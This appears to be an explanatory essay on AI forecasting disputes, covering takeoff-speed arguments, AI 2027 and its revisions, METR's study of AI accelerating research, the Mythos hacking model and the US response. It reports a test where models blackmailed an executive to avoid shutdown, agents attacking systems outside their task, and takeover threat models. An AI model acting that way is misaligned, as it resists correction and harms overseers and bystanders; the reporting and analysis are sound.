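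Yudkowsky's reason was a feedback loop in which an AI that is good at designing AI can design a better one, which is then better at designing AI. He illustrated this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. Human engineers set that pace, and he saw no reason why the next doubling should still take a year and a half if minds running a million times as fast took over the work.

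Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. People now use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for anything up to several months. Bostrom also wrote of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains his term "crossover" as the point where AI begins to supply most of the further improvement in AI. Bostrom thought growth after the crossover could be steep enough to give the leading project a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

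Bostrom therefore took seriously the idea that one project would pull away, but mainly after the crossover. In a discussion of the book, Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement still comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar rate. A crowded field is therefore unsurprising on Bostrom's account while people still do most of the research.

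Sacks described a real school of thought as though it were the only one, and this picture was already old by 2025. Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 that it had been common "a decade or two ago" to discuss a small team whose system went from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.

### Warners who expected a crowded field

Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who called for a pause in November 2026, had argued against this picture for years. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. He made this measurable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

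Christiano predicted that even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval, though with more warning than a fast one. World output would double in four years, growing about 19% a year. It now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

He answered Yudkowsky that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on the right graph and still take everyone by surprise. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 draws only a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society.

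The two men also differed on how many leaders to expect. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first such AI controls what happens next. In a gradual one, companies and governments compete as usual, and they have many chances to influence the outcome but nobody controls it. The gradual scenario closely resembles what Sacks saw in August 2025 and offered as proof that the doomers were wrong.

Christiano agreed with part of Sacks's reasoning. In a comment under Grace's 2014 post, he accepted that very fast changes could give one group a decisive advantage, but he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional without such changes. On this view, if there is no takeoff, no single AI company should come to dominate the world.

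Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to an objection very like the one Sacks made six years later. As Kokotajlo paraphrased it, there will always be other projects "only slightly less powerful" than the leader, and they will form coalitions against it. He answered that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years could be enough for a decisive advantage. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years is worth three years of ordinary progress. He added that the argument fails if secrets also leak ten times as fast, because rivals could then keep up by copying.

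### The AI 2027 scenario

The forecast that best fits Sacks's description is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published four months before his post. It tells a detailed story about the following years, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain stays months ahead of its rivals and uses AI to speed up its own research. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

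*AI 2027* put a precise date on a very uncertain event. Its introduction called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, a much weaker claim than that it will arrive in 2027. The scenario showed the path its writers thought most likely, and a forecaster's most likely year for an event can come well before the year by which they give it a 50% chance of having happened. Kokotajlo later wrote that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published.

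The scenario's takeoff was not due until 2027, but Sacks could have checked its entry for mid-2025, which was close to what happened. In that entry, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents bungled tasks in amusing ways and few people used them.

### Why the summer of 2025 looked like a refutation

Sam Altman had said that GPT-5 felt like an expert with a doctorate in every subject, and had told a podcaster that it made him feel useless. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reports that users encountered technical bugs, and that OpenAI suddenly cut off access to every older model, then quickly reversed the decision. GPT-5 set benchmark records, but many people found it worse in daily use. To people who had believed Altman, the promised acceleration seemed to have stopped.

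The economist Tyler Cowen, writing at Marginal Revolution, endorsed Sacks's post and called the replies under it "rather unconvincing". He did not say which forecast GPT-5 contradicted. Early progress would also be steady in a scenario where it speeds up only after AI takes over the research.

In The New York Times that September, Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, argued that making models bigger no longer yielded worthwhile improvements, that AGI by 2027 now looked remote, and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. He estimated that AGI was roughly 8 to 15 years away, and even 8 years is a short time for policy on something that could transform the economy.

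Some predictions of imminent AGI failed outright. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. If Krishnan meant this kind of forecast when he called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", his claim was only a few months premature.

The AI 2027 team then seemed to concede the point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo acknowledging that progress was "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that the group's timelines had become a bit longer still. By early 2026 he put the chance of full coding automation by 2029 at 50%. Critics could now say that the best-known forecasters of a takeoff were pushing back their own predicted dates.

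### "Thank God we have more time"

For MIT Technology Review's December 2025 series on AI hype, Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or promote AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner. Most said that over the year they had come to expect dangerous AI slightly later. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. The interviewees had not given up the cause, and they still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous.

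Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Hinton said that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were now saying AI was dangerous. Toner said that before ChatGPT, most people in the field had expected AGI to take many decades, while most estimates now ranged from a few years to 20. A delay of a year or two was small compared with that shift, and she thought the work would be urgent even if AGI were possible only within 30 years.

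Russell told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". The older literature supports him, though a critic may suspect that he was changing the subject after a summer of setbacks. Christiano's and Bostrom's arguments are about what happens once AI can do most of the research, and they apply equally whether that happens in 2027 or 2057. Russell's reply is a weaker defense of AI 2027, which has a year in its title. The reply also doesn't justify every policy. If AGI were 30 years off, governments would have good reason to fund research on controlling it but much less reason to stop companies from training the next model.

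### How the scenario's own predictions scored

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, they compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the forecast, and in July raised that estimate to about 75%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

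The details vary a lot:

- **Software repair.** On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programming problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Length of tasks.** The research group METR measures how long a coding task AI can complete with 80% reliability, counted in the time a person would need. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had first published, which contained an error.
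- **Money.** OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- **AI's help with research.** This was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start.

Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own scenario, but they preferred the less flattering of two ways to average the results. They calculated that a takeoff at 65% of the scenario's speed would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario was clearly too fast, but not by enough to test its account of what happens next.

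Forecast timelines then shortened again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast for the "automated coder" earlier. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said that better methods had made them more confident.

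| Date | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the scenario, full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation: even odds by 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: even odds by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), down from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers: even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
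| November 2026 | The same milestone: likely in 2027 (all the update's authors) |

### November 2026

The last of these changes came from evidence inside an AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study, conducted between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it.

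The estimated acceleration is highly uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment about material they can't see.

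Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in the methods behind it. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. Let *s* be the growth from methods and *c* the growth from computing power. If the total, *s* + *c*, doubles while *c* stays the same, methods must contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. If *c* is between half of *s* and equal to it, methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

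Cotra rounded this to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing does not change, output grows with the square root of labour, so a company needs 4 to 9 times the labour to get 2 to 3 times the output. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. Each step of the estimate rests on a simple assumption that could be wrong.

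Anthropic had just told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought the company had already met it.

Within days, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a follow-up to AI 2027 by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), took METR's figures to mean that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. AI 2027 had forecast that speed for five months later, and in February the group had marked this measure as behind schedule. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before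 2028.

Their own model had failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%. The forecast came from people worried about AI, and it predicted too little acceleration, the opposite of the error Sacks complained of.

The new dates warrant caution. The group published the update in a hurry, warned of possible mistakes, and relied most heavily on the METR report. Its methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several of them simply extend a recent trend. The group has also moved its forecasts later and then earlier within a year. Still, its reasons for each change are public, and anyone will be able to check the latest forecast by the end of 2027.

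*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in both Defense One and Nextgov/FCW, reported on other experts who now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

### Sacks's and Krishnan's claims in December 2026

| Claim | When they made it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The warners assumed a fast takeoff | True of Yudkowsky and roughly of AI 2027; false of Christiano | Unchanged |
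| They predicted one dominant model | Some did, once AI does most of the research | Not yet tested |
| The leading models are close together | True | Still true |
| Models are specialising | Partly true | Weak |
| Forecasts of mass job loss are overhyped | True so far | Still true so far |
| Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | True only of forecasts for 2025 | False of forecasts for the next few years |

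Sacks's observation about competition has held up well. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November, he described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Anyone who expected ordinary human research to put one company far ahead by now was wrong.

That still doesn't rule out a takeoff, because Sacks was comparing publicly available models. A takeoff would appear first in the models a company uses for its own research, and METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to find the acceleration it reported. A gap of a few months is close to the 0.3 years that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive. A lead that size matters little while every company advances at the old speed, but it would matter a great deal if the leader began moving ten times as fast. No company is known to be moving that fast. The drop in METR's estimate from 2 to 1.4 doesn't show whether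 Anthropic was pulling away from its rivals or partly catching up with them.

His observation about specialisation was the weakest. Companies tune and market models for particular customers, as they did in 2025, but this is evidence of demand rather than of limits on what a single model could learn. METR's main measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single score would be of little use if models were increasingly specialising in different kinds of work.

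Sacks has a better record on employment. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, agreed that large effects on jobs and economic output had not appeared by October. One reason Sacks gave was that AI was "still at zero" in setting its own objectives. That was a fair description of most products in 2025. It is harder to defend after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, although people had set the original task even in that case.

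Mathematics changed most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow the month before, though formal validation could take several years. He added that AI had by then solved hundreds of other important open problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Schmidt had forecast something like this in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

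These results contradict the idea that GPT-5 marked the end of rapid progress. A government that concluded from Krishnan's post that it had decades to prepare would now have to reconsider. The results don't make today's AI an AGI, however. Mathematics is unusually easy to train for because mathematicians can check a proof, and much of the work people do has no such test.

### Not here, not near, not dangerous

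In the dispute over GPT-5, people conflated the claims that AGI is not here yet, that it is not near, and that it would not be dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence.

AGI does not exist yet, as Kokotajlo and Marcus would both accept, and it didn't exist when the warnings began. Its absence refutes only the forecasts whose dates have passed, such as Musk's for 2025.

In August 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that AGI was near, and one weak product launch was some evidence for that doubt. The METR report and the mathematics results are stronger evidence that AGI is near. The question remains open because a lack of computing power or good ideas could stall the acceleration, though Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

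Neither answer settles whether AGI would be dangerous. Marcus thought it was years away but had still signed a letter asking for a pause. In September 2026, Trump promised superintelligence and called an AI takeover a hoax, a position that relied on superintelligence being safe rather than far off. The evidence for acceleration is also of little use in judging the danger from existing models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

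Sacks's post contains one argument about danger that would still apply after AGI arrived. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected many models of similar ability, each working with its own group of people, to keep one another in check. This is a serious reason to worry less about a single all-powerful AI, but it depends on people keeping control of their own models, which people who warn of catastrophe doubt will happen. Christiano's gradual takeoff also has many competing systems, and he still worried about catastrophe. Part of his reason was that a company afraid of falling behind has an incentive to hand more of its work to AI before it knows how to supervise it.

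## The Mythos warning of 2026 and the White House response

Eight months after Sacks wrote that the doomer narratives were wrong, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to attack them, and Anthropic feared what criminals and hostile governments would do with that skill. The danger it described was neither a fast takeoff nor human extinction. Within two months President Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's testing order, signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models early.

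### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could repair their own systems first. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. The company pledged up to $100 million in free use of the model.

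Anthropic offered evidence that outsiders could check. It described three flaws it had found that the software's maintainers had already repaired. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. For many of the flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets the company prove later that it already knew about the flaw. OpenAI had offered nothing comparable when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

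The warning was conditional and gave no date for the harm. Anthropic wrote that such skills would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Some people with no stake in the company found this persuasive. The software developer Simon Willison titled his post that day *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), and noted that Anthropic wanted to give the whole industry time to prepare.

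### What outside researchers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, ran its own tests of Mythos. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, supports much of Anthropic's account. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The Institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

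Those simulated networks were easier targets than real ones, because they had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. The Institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The main challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI tool for finding flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that small, cheap models which anyone can download had "recovered much of the same analysis" of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. He argued that such models were good enough for most of the searching. In a comparison reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, he said that many adequate detectives looking everywhere find more bugs than one brilliant detective who must guess where to look. But AISLE's test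 gave the models the relevant code and hints about what to look for. All eight models recognised the easier of two flaws, and only one fully recognised the harder. When Semgrep, another security company, gave several models the right files without such hints, none found either flaw. The Decoder noted that the sceptical studies also left open whether Mythos was better at building working attacks.

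Mythos had mixed results on real software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, had Mythos scan his code. It found one minor flaw, and he dismissed the launch as marketing. But cURL is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. In the Firefox browser, which is far larger, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that developers fixed in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This is the company's own count, and it includes flaws whether or not they were fixed.

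Rivals also caught up quickly. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out on 13 May that the British institute had rated GPT-5.5 and Mythos as comparable, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Mythos still led on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. It reached the most serious level on at least 16 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

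The sceptics showed that Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic had implied. This is a good argument against withholding the model, which achieves little if others can do most of the same work, but it does little to undermine the warning. If cheap models can find serious flaws in the world's software, the danger is greater than Anthropic described, and its forecast that the skill would soon spread came true within weeks. The Institute's forecasts had also been too low. In November 2025 it estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

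### Sacks and the blackmail test

Sacks discussed the announcement three days after it appeared, in the episode of All-In in which Palihapitiya compared Mythos with GPT-2. He said that Anthropic had a pattern of scaring people, and that one had to ask whether the company was "crying wolf". But he said this warning was "more on the real side".

To show the pattern, he cited a 2025 test in which one of Anthropic's models had resorted to blackmail. He argued that no such case had appeared in real use since then, and that the company had therefore frightened people about something that did not happen.

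In that study, which Anthropic published in June 2025, researchers gave AI models control of an email account at a fictional company. A model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down later that day. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, did so in 96% of the runs, and models from several other developers did so nearly as often. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. They said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use, and recommended caution about giving models access to sensitive information with little supervision.

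The study therefore showed what models would do in a contrived situation, and did not predict that blackmail would occur within a year. A crash test likewise shows what happens to a car at a speed most drivers never reach. Sacks presented the absence of real cases as something the company had failed to foresee, but its researchers had reported that absence themselves.

A year without known cases is evidence against reading the study to mean that ordinary users were in danger. Many people used these models, and if even a tiny share of conversations had ended in threats, some victims would probably have come forward, though people have reason to hide that they are being blackmailed. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in the situation the researchers built, because that situation hardly ever arises. A model would have to control someone's email, face a threat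 to its own operation and know a damaging secret, all at once. Developers may also have trained the behaviour out of later models, though anyone claiming this would need to show it.

The study's broader lesson was that a model pursuing a goal may take harmful steps nobody asked for. Later events supported this much better than they supported the fear of blackmail. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, AI agents attacked computer systems outside their task. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also refers to companies' recent disclosures of numerous hacking incidents by rogue models.

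Sacks's example was weak, but his reasoning about Mythos was sound. He trusted Anthropic less because of what he took to be its record, but still considered whether this particular claim was true. He avoided the mistake of the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", who stop checking whether there is a wolf.

### From first talks to an executive order

Throughout 2025, the administration had made plain its distaste for safety testing. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer quotes him complaining that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations" and promising that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

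By early May 2026 the White House was opposing, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. It was also considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. A White House official said talk of an executive order was speculation.

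On 5 May Lutnick's renamed centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Biden. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the centre had renegotiated these to suit the new administration's priorities. Some federal testing had therefore continued the whole time officials were mocking the idea.

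Officials disagreed about how strictly to control models like Mythos. TechCentral.ie described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as hawks who wanted tight restrictions to keep such models out of China's hands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favoured a voluntary arrangement that would give the government a first look. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the work was going.

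Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology figures, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final version allows up to 30 days.

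Trump signed that version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, whom they may choose together with the government. Taking part is voluntary, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

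The order's test for a covered model concerns only the model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The order contains no test of whether a model deceives its developers or escapes their control. Its opening paragraph repeats the administration's complaint about "overly burdensome regulation".

### Interventions in particular releases

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went well beyond a voluntary arrangement. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It restored Fable 5 worldwide at the end of the month, after the department relaxed the controls. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks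 making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI followed on 26 June, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, noted OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the long-term default, and warned that these restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, five days after the Financial Times published Krishnan's assurance that there would be no "FDA for AI".

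Critics on both left and right thought the voluntary programme was in practice an involuntary system of approval before release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agreed, reasoning that a company which had watched Anthropic lose its models for two weeks would not feel free to refuse a request. It accepted that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected to the secrecy and to the power the arrangement gives a president to reward friends and punish enemies. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

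The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over the military's use of its models. The June controls may therefore reflect hostility to the company as well as fear of its product. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government, so the restriction on GPT-5.6 is better evidence that officials were worried about the technology.

### September to December

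In the same week that Trump called an AI takeover a hoax, news reports described a government that was treating the risk as real. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reported that the administration was quietly split over whether to rein in AI, and that Trump himself was not worried. Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement in Congress on federal rules was "almost unimaginable this year". On 25 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

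The administration completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported this in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret a month later, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, revealed that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. By then the centre had its third name in about a year and a half, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

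Federal review of new models in December 2026 therefore rests on a voluntary order, an unpublished framework and the example the government made of Anthropic in June. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, and the current system does depend largely on him. Anthropic has relaxed its own restrictions. Since October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for access to its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos.

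### Did officials change their minds?

Critics including Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that Mythos showed officials should have taken these fears seriously all along. The best evidence for their view is the testing order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Under that order, developers were to report on models with possible military uses, which would presumably have included one as good at hacking as Mythos. Fifteen months later, his staff were rushing to design something similar.

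Tests have confirmed that Mythos had the skill Anthropic described, but nobody has confirmed the severe fallout in the same way, so the critics go too far if they say that events have proved the whole warning right. Anthropic can argue that its precautions helped, and its case is better than OpenAI's was with GPT-2 because defenders found thousands of flaws before Mythos was widely available. However, GPT-5.5 was on general release within weeks, so attackers did not have to wait for Mythos.

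Defenders of the administration can answer that it never denied this kind of danger. The predictions Sacks and Krishnan declared wrong in August 2025 were about takeoff, mass unemployment and imminent AGI, and neither man mentioned hacking. Rejecting forecasts of extinction as speculation is consistent with acting when a government laboratory measures a dangerous skill. Sacks drew roughly this distinction in April, and the June order follows it by making hacking ability the only test.

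This defence works for Sacks's post about takeoff, but not for Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" without saying which kind, or for Lutnick, who ridiculed the security standards that his department was enforcing a year later. It also leaves a practical problem, because a government that waits for a demonstrated danger needs somebody to demonstrate it in time. In April 2026 the US government learned about Mythos from the company that Sacks had accused of fear-mongering six months earlier.

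## How forecasts by the worried and the unworried have scored

People chose GPT-2, the pause letter and the election deepfakes as examples to make a point, and other selected cases could make AI forecasters look hopeless or brilliant. A fairer test scores all the forecasts that many people made in advance, with probabilities, on the same questions. Several groups have published results of this kind, and most show that forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

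### Scoring a probability

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't, and lower scores are better.

Suppose Ann gives an 80% chance that an AI will pass a certain exam by December, and Ben gives 30%. If an AI passes, Ann scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If none passes, Ann scores 0.64 and Ben 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

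Exaggerating confidence leads to a worse expected score under this rule. A person who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. One question shows very little, since unlikely things do happen. Comparing two forecasters takes dozens of questions, and both have to answer the same ones, because anyone can look accurate on easy questions.

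### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts, who knew about AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, who had proven records of accuracy, mostly on short-term questions about world affairs. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, partly to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds.

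By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The results for AI appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
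| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought each of these results unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off every time. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the result a probability of 8.6%, almost four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95 (lower is better), both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

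Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better forecasts about AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

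Members of both groups easily beat educated members of the public. On average, they did not beat two mechanical rules: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, against the superforecasters' 0.38%, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki. The more worried group was therefore less wrong about how fast AI would improve. This counts against the failed-predictions argument, but it doesn't show that worried people are better forecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals, it found no relationship between their accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

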